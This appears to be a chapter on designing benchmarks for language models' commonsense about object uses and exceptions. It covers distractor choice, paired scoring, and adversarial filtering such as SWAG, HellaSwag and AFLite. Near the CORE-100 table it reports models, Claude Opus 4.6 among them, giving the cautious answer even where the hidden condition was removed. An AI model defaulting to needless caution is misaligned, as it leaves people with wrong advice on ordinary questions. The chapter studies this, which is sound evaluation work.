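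When the task was to sweep a floor without a broom, GPT-3.5 never chose the wig, which it called "a hair accessory and not a cleaning tool". GPT-4o compared the strands of hair to bristles and chose the wig every time. Gjerde and colleagues picked these examples because the two models differed so much on them, so they are not typical of all 20 questions.

The wig question doesn't show which learned association led GPT-3.5 to answer wrongly. The model may have chosen the wrong options because buckets and laundry detergent are associated with brooms, the missing tool, or it may have rejected the wig because wigs are typically worn. To separate these explanations, a benchmark builder could replace the bucket and the detergent with objects unrelated to cleaning. If the model still rejects the wig, the wrong options' association with brooms is not the cause.

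### What a solver that follows association would score

A solver with no information about what objects can do would score quite differently on the three designs. The table shows the expected percentages if the builder has judged the associations correctly. The figure for the matched design is for a simple choice between the shirt and the glasses.

| Options | Guessing | Following association | Avoiding associated objects |
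|---|---|---|---|
| One workable and one unworkable, matched for relatedness | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| One workable, one associated, one irrelevant | 33 | 0 | 50 |
| One workable, two associated, one irrelevant | 25 | 0 | 50 |

Associated distractors make a good score more convincing. Suppose a model works out the answer to some questions and follows association on the rest. If it scores 76% on the questions with a ruler, a teapot and a stove, it must have worked out about 76% of them, because following association gives a wrong answer. With two matched options, it could score 76% by working out only 52% and guessing half of the rest correctly. For the same reason, Erik's towel should not be among the options on such a test, because it would dry his feet and association would lead to a right answer.

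If the object associated with the usual tool is always wrong, a solver can rule it out and guess among the others. As the last column of the table shows, this strategy scores 50% in both designs with associated distractors, well above chance and close to GPT-3.5's score on the questions by Yiu and colleagues. There is no sign that GPT-3.5 used this rule, but a model trained on thousands of such questions probably would, since the rule is a regularity in the data. The distractors meant to counter a learned association would then have introduced a dataset artifact.

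A solver that avoids associated objects must guess among the rest, so adding irrelevant objects lowers its score. With three irrelevant objects beside the workable one, it scores only 25%. Adding more associated objects does not help, because the solver rules them all out. The builder can also include questions in which the associated object is the right answer, so that a solver cannot score well by always following the association or always avoiding it.

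Longer lists also lower accuracy for reasons that have little to do with association. Qian and colleagues tested newer models on a different set of tool problems and found that accuracy fell as the number of distractors rose, most noticeably between three and nine. A builder who compares a three-option test with a ten-option test should therefore not attribute the whole difference to the kind of distractor.

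### Making sure the associated answer is wrong

Objects that go together often have physical properties in common, so a distractor chosen for its association may also be a workable answer. For example, a ruler is a reasonable tool for drawing a circle if somebody holds one end still and swings the other end around with a pencil against it. This is more awkward than tracing around a teapot, but a model that chooses the ruler because it can be used this way has reasoned about affordances and still gets no credit.

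Gjerde and colleagues aimed for unambiguous options, but their questions have similar weak points. GPT-3.5 defended choosing a plate by noting that it holds a little water. It also suggested pushing the dirt along with an upside-down bucket, which might work about as well as a wig. People disagreed with the intended answer about one time in seven. Some were surely careless, but others may have reasonably preferred another object.

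A better wrong option is often found alongside the usual tool but lacks the property that the task needs. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik's *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), an earlier version of the same study, describes another question, in which the task is to hold a hot cup of coffee without a mug sleeve. A plant pot works because it insulates the hand. The associated object is a coffee lid, which goes with the cup in cafés but does not cover the part that people hold.

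Before releasing a benchmark, a builder can check this with the rating method used by Glenberg and Robertson, asking people to rate how well each option would work without telling them which is meant to be right. The shirt and the glasses would pass easily, since workable and unworkable objects differed by about three points in the original ratings. If the ruler received a middling rating, the builder could replace it or reword the question to ask for the most practical object.

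### Whether learning from text is enough

Researchers disagree about what these results imply about language models. Glenberg and Robertson concluded that theories of meaning based on word statistics are inadequate, because people can judge new uses that the statistics do not distinguish. Curt Burgess, who had helped develop another of the models they criticised, objected in *Theory and operational definitions in computational memory models* (2000), published in the same issue of the journal. Glenberg and Robertson's experiment had tested only one way of extracting information from text. As Jones and colleagues point out, a single text-trained model that distinguishes the uses is enough to undermine a claim about all such models, and GPT-3 distinguished them to some extent.

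They offer two readings of their results. One is that as models grow, they will extract more information about objects and the remaining gap will close. The other is that there is a limit to what models can learn from text, and people rely on something that models lack. Glenberg favours bodily experience as the explanation. According to the workshop report *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022), Glenberg hypothesises that people mentally simulate an action such as fanning flames with a map, and that language models struggle because they have only the distribution of words to go on.

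Yiu and colleagues also lean towards a limit. They distinguish imitation, which passes on what people already know, from innovation, which requires new information about the world, and argue that language models are mainly good at imitation. They write cautiously that learning from large amounts of text "may not be sufficient" for discovering new uses of tools. The press release from the Association for Psychological Science, *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation* (2023), went much further, stating that AI lacks the human ability to innovate. One model picked the workable object 76% of the time, which does not fit that claim.

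Gjerde and colleagues read the same scores as a sign of progress, since GPT-4 was less than 10 points behind the children. They argue that GPT-4o succeeded on their own questions by breaking objects down into properties, such as being waterproof or having strands, and recombining those properties for a new purpose. The written assessments are consistent with this, but they are weaker evidence about how the model made its choice, because a model can produce a sensible explanation without having used it.

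Telling GPT-4o to assess each object in writing gave it no new information about swimming caps or wigs, yet it closed most of the gap between the model's score and people's. So a good part of that gap came from the model failing to use what it had already learned. Jones and colleagues had listed the lack of a deliberate reasoning process as a possible explanation for the gap, as an alternative to the lack of a body. In the survey that followed the human test, 65% of people said that they had visualised the objects and 23% that they had reasoned about properties. People may well rely on simulation, as Glenberg believes, but the scores suggest that it isn't the only way to reach the right answer.

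None of this shows that text alone is enough, because GPT-4 also learned from images and human feedback. Yiu and colleagues say they cannot tell which of these explains its lead over the other models. A 2012 study cited by Jones and colleagues suggests that perceptual information helps. It added people's ratings of perceptual features to a word-statistics model, which then ranked the towel above the shirt and the shirt above the glasses, as people do.

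"Innovation" also covers more than these tests measure, since choosing a teapot from a list of three objects is easier than thinking of a teapot unprompted. Children in the study by Yiu and colleagues chose the right object 85% of the time, but Rawlings and Legare (2021) report in *Toddlers, Tools, and Tech* that most children fail simple challenges such as making a hook to lift a basket out of a tube. A benchmark with answer options can show that a model recognises an unusual use, but not that it could think of one.

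On that narrower claim, the evidence favours the view that models were closing the gap. The newest model in these comparisons is GPT-4o, which is now several generations old, but rerunning the old questions on a current model would not be a reliable test because the model may have seen them in training. Gjerde and colleagues put their questions online, and the scenarios about Erik and Mike have been in print since 2000. When Yiu and colleagues gave models another of their tests, some cited the researchers' own published articles as the source of their answers. A fair comparison needs new questions written to the same design.

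*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested people and 46 open-weight models on everyday questions about cause and effect in which changing one word reverses the right answer. In one item about soup, the change made "colder" correct, and both people and models tended to get it wrong. The models' mistakes resembled each other and the human ones. As with the MacGyver problems, a model's mistake is less informative when people make it too. Benchmark builders therefore need human results for each wrong option as well as each question, collected under the same conditions as the model's.

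## Balancing usual and unusual cases

If every question in a test calls for an unusual use, a model can succeed by avoiding the familiar answer. Suppose every question asks whether to drive in a nail with a hammer or a stone, and something is always wrong with the hammer. A model can get full marks by always picking the stone because it is less strongly associated with the task in ordinary text. The test therefore also needs questions in which the hammer is sound and is the right answer.

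### The right share of unusual cases

Each question in a two-option test might pair an option commonly associated with the task with an unusual one. If the unusual option is correct in a share p of the questions, a solver that always picks the associated option scores 1 − p, and a solver that always picks the unusual option scores p. With 80% unusual cases, the first scores 20% and the second 80%. At p = 0.5, both score 50%, the same as guessing.

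A balanced test still allows shortcuts if the wording reveals which questions are unusual cases. Suppose every unusual case contains the phrase "without a hammer" and no usual case does. A solver could score 100% by picking the odd option when the phrase appears and the most strongly associated option otherwise. Benchmark builders can make this harder by writing pairs of nearly identical questions with opposite answers. For example, one question could offer a stone and a steel hammer, and the other a stone and an inflatable hammer.

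Paired scoring gives credit only when a model answers both questions in a pair correctly. A solver that always picks the hammer, or always picks the stone, gets exactly one question right in each pair, so it scores 50% on single questions and zero on pairs. Random guessing scores 25% on pairs. Paired scoring also lowers scores more for occasional mistakes. Someone who gets 95% of single questions right, with errors scattered at random, gets only about 90% of pairs right, so a model's paired score should be reported with a human paired score.

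Pairing usual and unusual cases does not rule out every shortcut. "Inflatable" is a strange word to put before "hammer", and a solver could treat any strange word as a signal to switch options. A benchmark builder can catch this by adding a third version in which the strange word does not change the answer, such as a glittery hammer.

### Sweet apples and rotten apples

Do and Pavlick (2021), in *Are Rotten Apples Edible?*, built a balanced test called WINOVENTI, which covers the properties of objects instead of their uses. Their target was BERT-large, a bigger version of BERT, which fills in a missing word in a sentence. They worked in five steps:

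1. **Find the model's associations.** They had BERT-large complete "The apple is ..." and "The apple is not ...". BERT tends to ignore "not", so a word that ranked near the top for both sentences, such as "edible", was one that it linked with apples in any context.
2. **Collect exceptions.** Paid workers supplied adjectives for cases where the association is false, such as "inedible" for an apple made of plastic.
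3. **Keep the exceptions that the model disfavours.** Do and Pavlick dropped any exception that BERT-large already found more probable than the association. For example, it preferred "empty" to "full" for a mug. This left 2,745 combinations of a noun, an association and an exception.
4. **Write the contexts.** Workers wrote two opening sentences that differ by one word. If the apple is sweet, "edible" is the better ending, and if it is rotten, "inedible" is.
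5. **Check the pairs.** Three workers judged each pair. Do and Pavlick removed pairs in which both endings made sense, or in which the changed word was a synonym of the answer. They discarded 502 of 2,678 pairs and kept 2,176.

BERT-large chose the right word in 89.8% of usual cases and 18.4% of exceptions, while people scored 91.1% and 90.2%. BERT-large's average of 54.1% is close to what a model would get by guessing, but a guessing model would score about 50% on each half.

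Do and Pavlick do not report a paired score, but its possible range can be calculated from the error rates on usual cases and exceptions. BERT-large was wrong on 10.2% of the usual cases and 81.6% of the exceptions. If those errors never fell in the same pair, 91.8% of pairs would contain an error and 8.2% would be fully correct. If they overlapped as much as possible, every pair with a correct exception would be fully correct, which gives 18.4%. The paired score therefore lies between 8.2% and 18.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing. For people, the same calculation gives a range of 81.3% to 90.2%.

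The third step selected pairs in which BERT-large preferred the association without any context, so without the opening sentences it would have scored 100% on usual cases and zero on exceptions. Its 18.4% on exceptions therefore shows how often a word such as "rotten" changed the model's answer, and does not estimate its accuracy on exceptions in general. The selection did not use the other eleven models in the study, and they still scored only 19.4% to 32.4% on exceptions, compared with 77.4% to 85.8% on usual cases.

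A model can answer both questions in a pair correctly by association. In one pair, Regina either screams or shivers when she picks up a pan, and the model has to say whether the pan is hot or cold. "Shivered" is not a synonym of "cold", so the pair passes the fifth step, but the two words often occur together, and a model could match them without considering the pan.

### Which cases count as usual

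Do and Pavlick also measured how much associations differ between models. They divided the number of associations that two models share by the number that at least one of them makes, so identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. When they counted only each model's top-ranked word, the other models scored between 0.42 and 0.65 against BERT-large. With the top five words, the scores fell to between 0.04 and 0.17. Some associations were peculiar to one model, such as "adjustable", which made up 41% of the associations from the largest version of ALBERT, a relative of BERT.

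A wrong answer that misleads one model may therefore not mislead another. Without the context, RoBERTa-large ranked the associated answer higher in only 994 of the 2,176 pairs, and all twelve models did so in only 94. Models outside the BERT family often gave both answers a low probability, so some of their errors were near-ties that had little to do with a strong association.

For a builder who wants to compare many models, asking people which use of an object they think of first is the safer way to sort the questions. Having a language model sort them is cheaper but risky, because *Hey, guess what* (Chi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that in most of its experiments language models lacked the knowledge to judge how typical an event is. A low probability from a language model is also a poor guide to whether an unusual use would work, since *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) reports that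 language models' predictions do not reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones. Either kind of labelling error would change p without the builder noticing.

### What a training set teaches

Many benchmarks include training questions, where the mix of usual and unusual cases also matters. Do and Pavlick trained six of the smaller models on parts of WINOVENTI. Training on exceptions alone quickly raised scores on new exceptions, but scores on usual cases fell at the same time. Training on an even mix helped only slightly with exceptions, and the models still did far better on usual cases.

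Do and Pavlick conclude that the models' associations are shallow. The results would also be expected if the models had learned to pick the less associated word. When every training question is an unusual case, that choice is always right and is easier to learn than reading the context. With an even mix of usual and unusual cases, always choosing the more or the less associated word gives no advantage.

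If a benchmark's training and test questions both came from a pool of unusual object uses, training would raise the test score even if the model had learned nothing about objects, and the builder would see only the improvement. The builder can detect this by keeping a set of usual cases and reporting the model's scores on it before and after training.

Balanced training data can remove a fixed preference without teaching the ability being tested. *RICA* (Zhou, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) tested models on statements about made-up things, such as whether a prindag that is lighter than a fluberg should float "more" or "less". Before training, the models strongly favoured positive words such as "more" and "easier". They scored only about 50% because positive and negative answers were equally common, but the same preference would have made them look competent on a test where "more" was usually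 right.

Training on a balanced set reduced the preference. The best models reached nearly 90% on new statements that a program had generated in the same way, but every model stayed near 50% on statements that people had reworded more freely. People scored 91.7% on a sample of both kinds.

### Scoring complementary statements in pairs

*COM2SENSE* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark built around paired scoring. It has about 4,000 pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ by a few words. For example, it is true that a mop is better than a broom for cleaning up dropped milk, but replacing "milk" with "cereal" makes the statement false. Neither statement has to describe an unusual case, so the pairs mainly guard against a model that leans towards answering "true" or "false".

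Paid workers wrote the statements and earned a bonus when one fooled a RoBERTa model. Singh and colleagues discarded pairs in which neither statement fooled the model. They intended the benchmark for evaluation, so they put only 20% of the pairs in the training set and 70% in the test set. They kept both statements of a pair in the same set.

The first two columns of figures below show their results after training, in percent. The last column is the share of pairs in which a model gives both statements the same answer. Since the two statements have opposite answers, the model then gets exactly one right, so this share is twice the difference between the single and paired scores.

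| | Single statements correct | Both statements correct | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| BERT-base | 51.8 | 12.9 | 77.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 59.4 | 33.3 | 52.1 |
| DeBERTa-large | 63.5 | 45.3 | 36.5 |
| UnifiedQA-3B | 71.3 | 51.3 | 40.1 |
| People | 96.5 | 95.0 | 3.0 |

BERT-base scored slightly above chance on single statements but well below chance on pairs. It gave the same answer to both statements in more than three-quarters of pairs. UnifiedQA-3B, the best model, did so in 40% of pairs.

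It also matters whether a model sees the two halves together. When Singh and colleagues showed DeBERTa-large both statements and asked which was true, it scored 70.6%. They take this as evidence that multiple choice makes surface clues easier to exploit. They may be right, but seeing both statements also shows a model which words matter, which would help even a model that doesn't rely on surface clues. Chance also explains part of the 25-point gap between this score and the model's paired score, since guessing scores 50% on the choice and 25% on the pair. Builders who want to use paired scoring should present the two statements separately.

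Complete pairs also helped in training. After training on 800 statements, DeBERTa-large reached a paired score of 40.5% when the statements came from 400 complete pairs, but only 19.0% when they came from 800 different pairs. This is more encouraging than the result of mixed training on WINOVENTI, though the models and tasks were different. Builders who release training questions should include both statements from each pair.

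### Whether current models still fail on exceptions

BERT-large is tiny by current standards, and its results are weak evidence about today's models. Results from tests in 2025 and 2026 vary by task. Models that interpret images still do much worse on unusual cases than on usual ones. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) edited pictures of familiar things, for instance to give a rabbit four ears, and asked 16 models to count the altered part. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on edited pictures, the models gave the usual number. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the edited ones.

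Warning the models that some pictures had unrealistic counts raised their average on edited pictures by only 4.3 points. Letting four of the models reason first raised their average by 3.8 points. An earlier test with yes/no questions had found an even larger gap between original and edited pictures. According to *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), five models answered correctly for every original picture, for example that an animal had four legs, but for only 25% of the edited ones.

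Text-only tests of rules with exceptions are harder to interpret. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested 28 models from 2023 and 2024 on generalisations such as "birds fly". The best, Claude 3 Opus, scored 96.5% on the uncontroversial patterns of inference. But the models did unevenly on the simplest pattern. When asked whether a conclusion was reasonable, they correctly said yes 80.5% of the time on average. When asked whether it followed strictly, they correctly said no only 25.1% of the time. A program that said yes 80% of the time regardless of the question would score about the same.

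In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tested newer models on conversations in which each new fact supports or overturns an earlier conclusion. GPT-5.1 was right about 97% of the time when the fact supported its earlier conclusion and 3.5% when the fact overturned it. Reasoning at length reduced the gap between the two accuracies from 67 points to less than one for Qwen3-32B, but GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, had a gap of 67 points.

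These conversations use made-up words, so the models were holding on to a conclusion from earlier in the conversation, not relying on a learned association about real objects. There are no human scores for comparison. When a fact sounded negative but changed nothing, Llama-3.1-70B said it weakened the conclusion 84% of the time, which supports adding a third version to each pair, as with the glittery hammer.

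On everyday advice, the gap has mostly reversed. In February 2026, a question spread online about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most models answered "walk", although the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model might answer "drive" because it has taken this into account, or because it always treats driving as the safer answer. Asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card, when walking makes sense, can distinguish the two.

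CORE-100 contains 100 such pairs, in which a small edit removes the hidden condition. In one pair, the edit changes a couch to a lamp, which is light enough to carry. Five people judged each version. A pair stayed in only if at least four agreed on the answers to both versions and the edit reversed the answer. The table gives the percentage of right answers for five of the ten models.

| | Hidden condition applies | Condition removed | Average |
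|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 88 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 83 | 91.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 82 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 69 | 80.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 61 | 70.5 |
| People | 96 | 90 | 93.3 |

All ten models did better on the exceptions than on the ordinary cases, the opposite of BERT-large. On a test made only of exceptions, Claude Opus 4.6 would have ranked first with a perfect score, but it ranks fourth when both kinds of case are averaged. In 19 of the 100 pairs, its most common answer was the cautious one for both cases. This is very close to picking the odd option, though the models may have learned it from general caution rather than from a benchmark. The human scores are somewhat inflated, because the same ratings were used to choose which pairs to keep.

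The original failure also persists. When the hidden condition was that some object had to be present, as in the car wash example, the models were right only 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of condition. A single average would hide that models both miss this condition and apply conditions that are not there.

Whether a model errs more when a condition applies or when it does not can depend on how carefully the builder made the pairs. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) used scenarios from an older collection and had a language model grade the answers. On those scenarios, GPT-OSS-120B scored 69% when the condition applied and 87% when it did not. On CORE-100, it scored 87% when the condition applied and 76% when it did not. Li and colleagues audited 100 pairs from the older collection and found that only four met their standard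 for a minimal edit.

They also found that paired scoring changes how well attempts to improve models appear to work. They tested four models with three prompts, one of which asked the model to list the necessary conditions before answering. Only one of the twelve combinations reliably made a model better at telling the two versions apart, and the gain was about 4 points. Listing conditions left GPT-5.4's score on the exceptions almost unchanged but made it wrong more often on the ordinary cases, which a test of exceptions alone would have missed.

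Benchmark builders who use a language model to grade answers need a separate answer key for each version in a pair. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a shared key that described the hidden condition, and it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the ordinary versions as wrong. When the key contained only the question and its correct answer, the model graded 480 responses without error.

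## Filtering out questions that simple classifiers predict

Balanced and paired questions counter the shortcuts that a benchmark builder has thought of, such as always picking the odd object. A model may learn others, including patterns of wording too subtle for a person to notice. In adversarial filtering, the builder looks for these shortcuts by training a classifier on part of the data, then changes or deletes the remaining questions that the classifier answers easily.

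Builders adapted the filtering method to different kinds of question. For SWAG and HellaSwag, a program wrote the wrong answers, so the builders could replace easy ones with harder ones. For WinoGrande and PIQA, people wrote the questions and the builders had no spare answers, so they used the AFLite algorithm to delete whole questions.

### Replacing easy wrong answers in SWAG

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) contains 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. In one, a woman on stage takes a seat at the piano, and the model being tested chooses among four continuations. The right one, in which she nervously sets her fingers on the keys, is the video's real next caption. A language model wrote the wrong ones, which avoids the patterns that human question writers introduce but adds patterns specific to generated text.

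To make the generated endings harder to recognise, Zellers and colleagues had the program write 1,023 different endings for each caption and chose from this pool in a loop:

1. They assigned nine generated endings to each question.
2. They split the questions at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. They trained a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from generated ones.
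4. In the test part, they looked for generated endings that the classifier rated below the real one. They replaced two of these per question with unused endings that the classifier found more convincing.
5. They made a new random split, trained a new classifier and continued until its accuracy stopped falling.

The classifier combined four small models that could detect only style. One used the length of the text and the probability a language model assigned to it. The other three used the words in the ending, short runs of words, and the order of the 100 most common words. Their combined accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. Paid workers then compared the real ending with five generated endings that remained after filtering, and Zellers and colleagues dropped any generated ending that a worker judged to be gibberish or the best of the set.

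The best model that Zellers and colleagues tested on SWAG scored 59.2%, and people scored 88%. The word-counting classifier that had scored 67% on SNLI when given half of each question scored only 29.0% on SWAG, where guessing gives 25%. So the loop removed the clues that simple models could detect. Zellers and colleagues warned that subtler clues probably remained, because the filter checked only style, mainly in the second sentence.

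### Why SWAG fell to BERT

BERT appeared soon afterwards and scored 86.7%, almost matching people. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how by training and testing BERT on damaged versions of the questions. Given only the endings, BERT still scored 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, it scored 60.4%, slightly more than the best earlier model had scored on intact questions.

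Some of the 74.8% may reflect real knowledge. A few wrong endings, such as riding a horse using a hose, are absurd in any context, and the original filter was designed to leave these in. But a score of 60.4% on scrambled words suggests that BERT mostly learned which words the program tended to use. BERT also scored only 34.6% when Zellers and colleagues trained it on SWAG and tested it on their new benchmark.

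Either the filter had been too weak or the generated endings had been too poor. Running the loop again with BERT-Large as the classifier helped separate these explanations. On endings from SWAG's original program, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, even though the loop was now choosing the endings that were hardest for BERT. On endings written by OpenAI's GPT, it fell below 30%. The original endings were therefore a large part of the problem. If all the wrong answers available to a filter share a telltale style, even the best selection from them will have it.

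### What HellaSwag changed

HellaSwag has 70,000 questions, with endings written by GPT and filtered using BERT-Large. Zellers and colleagues kept some of the video captions and added how-to articles from WikiHow, for which GPT wrote two-sentence endings. GPT was more likely to make a mistake that a reader would notice in a longer ending, but BERT also had more to detect. The filtering loop reduced BERT's accuracy to about 35%, 40% and 50% on WikiHow endings of one, two and three sentences, respectively.

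Filtering that makes questions hard for a model can also make them hard for people. After filtering, BERT scored 25.5% on the short video captions, which is chance, but people scored only 60% because the loop had selected "wrong" endings that were in fact reasonable. On WikiHow questions, BERT scored 41.1% and people 93.5%. Zellers and colleagues then had workers rate the endings, replaced those that seemed realistic and kept the questions on which people agreed most. This raised human accuracy on the captions to 94%, and BERT's accuracy rose as well.

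A benchmark of unusual object uses would face the same risk, because a filter that selects convincing wrong tools will sometimes select one that works, such as a ruler for drawing a circle. People therefore need to check the options again after filtering.

People scored 95.6% on the finished HellaSwag benchmark, and BERT-Large scored 47.3%. Zellers and colleagues estimated from the scores of earlier models that reaching human accuracy just by training larger models would take 100,000 years on a single graphics processor of the time. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) reports that a model scored 93% within about two years. Later checks found faults in many of the benchmark's questions.

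Zellers and colleagues expected stronger models to arrive and proposed building a new version of the benchmark each time, using the best available generator and filter. They pointed out that this works only if generators keep making mistakes. Current language models rarely give a simple caption a nonsensical ending, so benchmark builders now have to ask for wrong endings instead of collecting accidental ones.

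### AFLite step by step

AFLite works on questions that have no spare wrong answers to swap in. *WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for questions modelled on an older test, the Winograd Schema Challenge. In one example from that test, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, and the model has to work out that "it" is the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes the suitcase the right answer.

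Workers wrote 77,000 questions in pairs of this kind, and about 53,000 passed a check by three other people. The filtering then went as follows:

1. **Prepare a model.** Sakaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, which they then discarded.
2. **Compute embeddings.** They used this model to turn each of the remaining 47,000 questions into an embedding, a fixed list of numbers that represents the text.
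3. **Train simple classifiers.** They drew *m* = 10,000 questions at random and trained a linear classifier on them. It adds up the numbers in an embedding, each with its own weight, and chooses an option according to the total. The classifier then predicted the answers to all the questions outside its training sample. They repeated this with new random draws until they had *n* = 64 classifiers.
4. **Score the questions.** A question's score is the share of its predictions that were correct. Only classifiers that had not trained on the question count.
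5. **Remove the easiest.** They deleted the questions with the highest scores, up to *k* = 500 at a time, as long as the score was at least τ = 0.75.
6. **Repeat.** They trained new classifiers on what remained, and stopped when fewer than 500 questions reached the threshold. They would also have stopped if fewer than 10,000 questions had remained.

Suppose about 14,500 questions remain. Each classifier trains on 10,000 and predicts the other 4,500, so each question receives about 20 predictions from the 64 classifiers. If 17 are correct, the question's score is 17/20 = 0.85, which is above the threshold. Filtering removes the question if it is among the 500 with the highest scores. Otherwise it stays, and new classifiers score it again in the next round. A question with 14 correct predictions scores 0.70, which is too low for removal in that round.

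Le Bras and colleagues later supplied a theory for this procedure. They define the *representation bias* of a set of questions as the accuracy that simple classifiers can be expected to reach when they train on one part of the set and predict the rest. When the parts are random draws of a fixed size, this equals the average of the questions' scores:

R(S) = (1/|S|) × Σ s(i)

Here S is the set of questions, |S| is the number of questions in it, and s(i) is the expected score of question i. The ideal subset of a given size is the one with the lowest R, but there are far too many subsets to try. AFLite approximates this subset by removing the questions with the highest scores in each round. It has to recompute the scores every round because removing questions changes what the classifiers can learn from the rest.

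Filtering with linear classifiers takes little compute because the large model processes each question only once, whereas the loop used for HellaSwag retrains BERT-Large in every round. The classifiers are simple, but their inputs are embeddings from RoBERTa, a capable model that has processed the whole question. A high score may therefore mean that the question contains a crude clue, or that RoBERTa has already computed the answer and the classifier is only extracting it from the embeddings.

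### What AFLite did to WinoGrande and PIQA

AFLite kept 12,282 WinoGrande questions, about a quarter of those it started with. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test questions and people scored 94.0%. A version of RoBERTa that saw only the words near the blank in each question scored 50.0%, the same as guessing, so associations with nearby words were little help.

Sakaguchi and colleagues report the separation between the embeddings of questions whose right answer is option 1 and those whose right answer is option 2. AFLite reduced this separation from 2.53 to 0.12, where zero means that the two groups overlap completely. Deleting questions at random left it at 2.51, and a filter based on single words left it at 2.42. They do not report RoBERTa's accuracy on an unfiltered test set, so how much AFLite lowered that accuracy is unknown.

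This is good evidence that AFLite catches patterns that word counts miss. It is weaker evidence that the clues are gone, because Sakaguchi and colleagues measured the separation in the same embeddings they had used to choose which questions to delete. Another model's embeddings might still separate the groups.

In one deleted pair of questions, a monkey loved to play with balls but ignored blocks because he found them exciting or, in the other version, dull. A model can work out whether "them" means the balls or the blocks by matching words of similar sentiment, "exciting" with "loved" and "dull" with "ignored". That method does not help with one of the kept questions, in which Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, and the model must decide which of them had less time to get ready for school.

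Sakaguchi and colleagues describe the monkey pattern as a dataset-specific bias, but it is also partly true of the world, because animals play with things they find exciting. AFLite measures only whether classifiers can predict an answer, so it cannot distinguish between dataset artifacts, learned associations, and the knowledge the benchmark is meant to test.

Their training results raise a further question. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on the same filtered test questions after three kinds of training.

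| Training questions | Number | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered only | 9,248 | about 50 |
| Random sample, including deleted questions | 10,234 | 74.7 |
| All, including deleted questions | 40,938 | 79.1 |

Training on the deleted questions raised RoBERTa's score from chance to 75%, so it evidently learned something from them that also works on the kept ones. This could mean that many clues survived filtering in a form that the linear classifiers could not use. It could also mean that the deleted questions were mostly sound, and RoBERTa learned from them how to apply knowledge it already had.

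AFLite also left about a third of the filtered questions without their partner, because the classifiers could predict the answer to one version more easily than the other. Benchmark builders who plan to use paired scoring should therefore keep or remove each pair as a whole.

For PIQA, Bisk and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Large on 5,000 PIQA questions, used it to compute embeddings for the rest, and ran AFLite on those embeddings. They do not say how many questions AFLite removed or how scores changed, so PIQA does not show how much filtering added beyond the use of Instructables prompts.

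The filter may also have changed the balance between usual and unusual uses. BERT was good at linking objects with their prototypical uses, so questions about those uses were probably easier to predict and more likely to be removed. This would suit the builders' purpose, but on a test with one usual and one unusual option, it could make well over half of the correct answers unusual and reward a solver that always picks the unusual object. A builder who has labelled the questions can check for this by counting each kind before and after filtering.

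### Inference datasets before and after filtering

Le Bras and colleagues report results from before and after filtering, which are missing for WinoGrande and PIQA. They began with artificial data in which each point belonged to one of two rings. A linear classifier normally cannot tell which ring a point belongs to. They planted clues in three-quarters of the points by adding numbers that revealed the correct ring.

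When the gap between the rings was widest, a linear classifier used these clues to score 83.5%, but it scored only 50.7% after AFLite removed the most predictable points. A more flexible classifier, which could learn the shape of the rings, fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. When the rings were closer together, it fell further, from 83.8% to 70.7%. AFLite therefore removed most of the benefit of the planted clues, but it also lowered the accuracy of a classifier that could do the real task.

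They then filtered SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs in which Gururangan and colleagues had found telltale words. The table gives accuracy in percent. The middle column is for models trained on a random sample the same size as the filtered training set.

| | All 550,000 training pairs | Random 92,000 | Filtered 92,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 87.6 | 57.0 |
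| RoBERTa, second sentence only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

Having less training data explains only about 4 points of RoBERTa's 30-point drop. The fall in the third row is the best sign that filtering removed shortcuts, because a model that sees only the second sentence has to rely on clues in that sentence. Its score of 48.5% is still above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. Part of the excess may be because the filtered set has more pairs labeled "neutral", and a model could choose that label every time.

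Repeating the filtering process made the remaining questions harder for RoBERTa. When Le Bras and colleagues instead removed the same number of questions in one step with one classifier, RoBERTa scored 72.1%, about 10 points more than after the full procedure.

Another experiment tested whether models rely less on shortcuts after training on filtered data. It used a larger filtered set of 182,000 pairs for training, and test questions from other sources that are unlikely to share SNLI's artifacts. The clearest gains were on HANS, which contains sentence pairs that use nearly the same words although the second sentence does not follow from the first, such as "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". On the three kinds of HANS question, RoBERTa scored 94.1%, 46.3% and 38.5% after training on the filtered set, compared with 88.4%, 28.2% and 21.7% after training on all the data.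 Training on a random sample of 182,000 pairs gave much lower scores than either.

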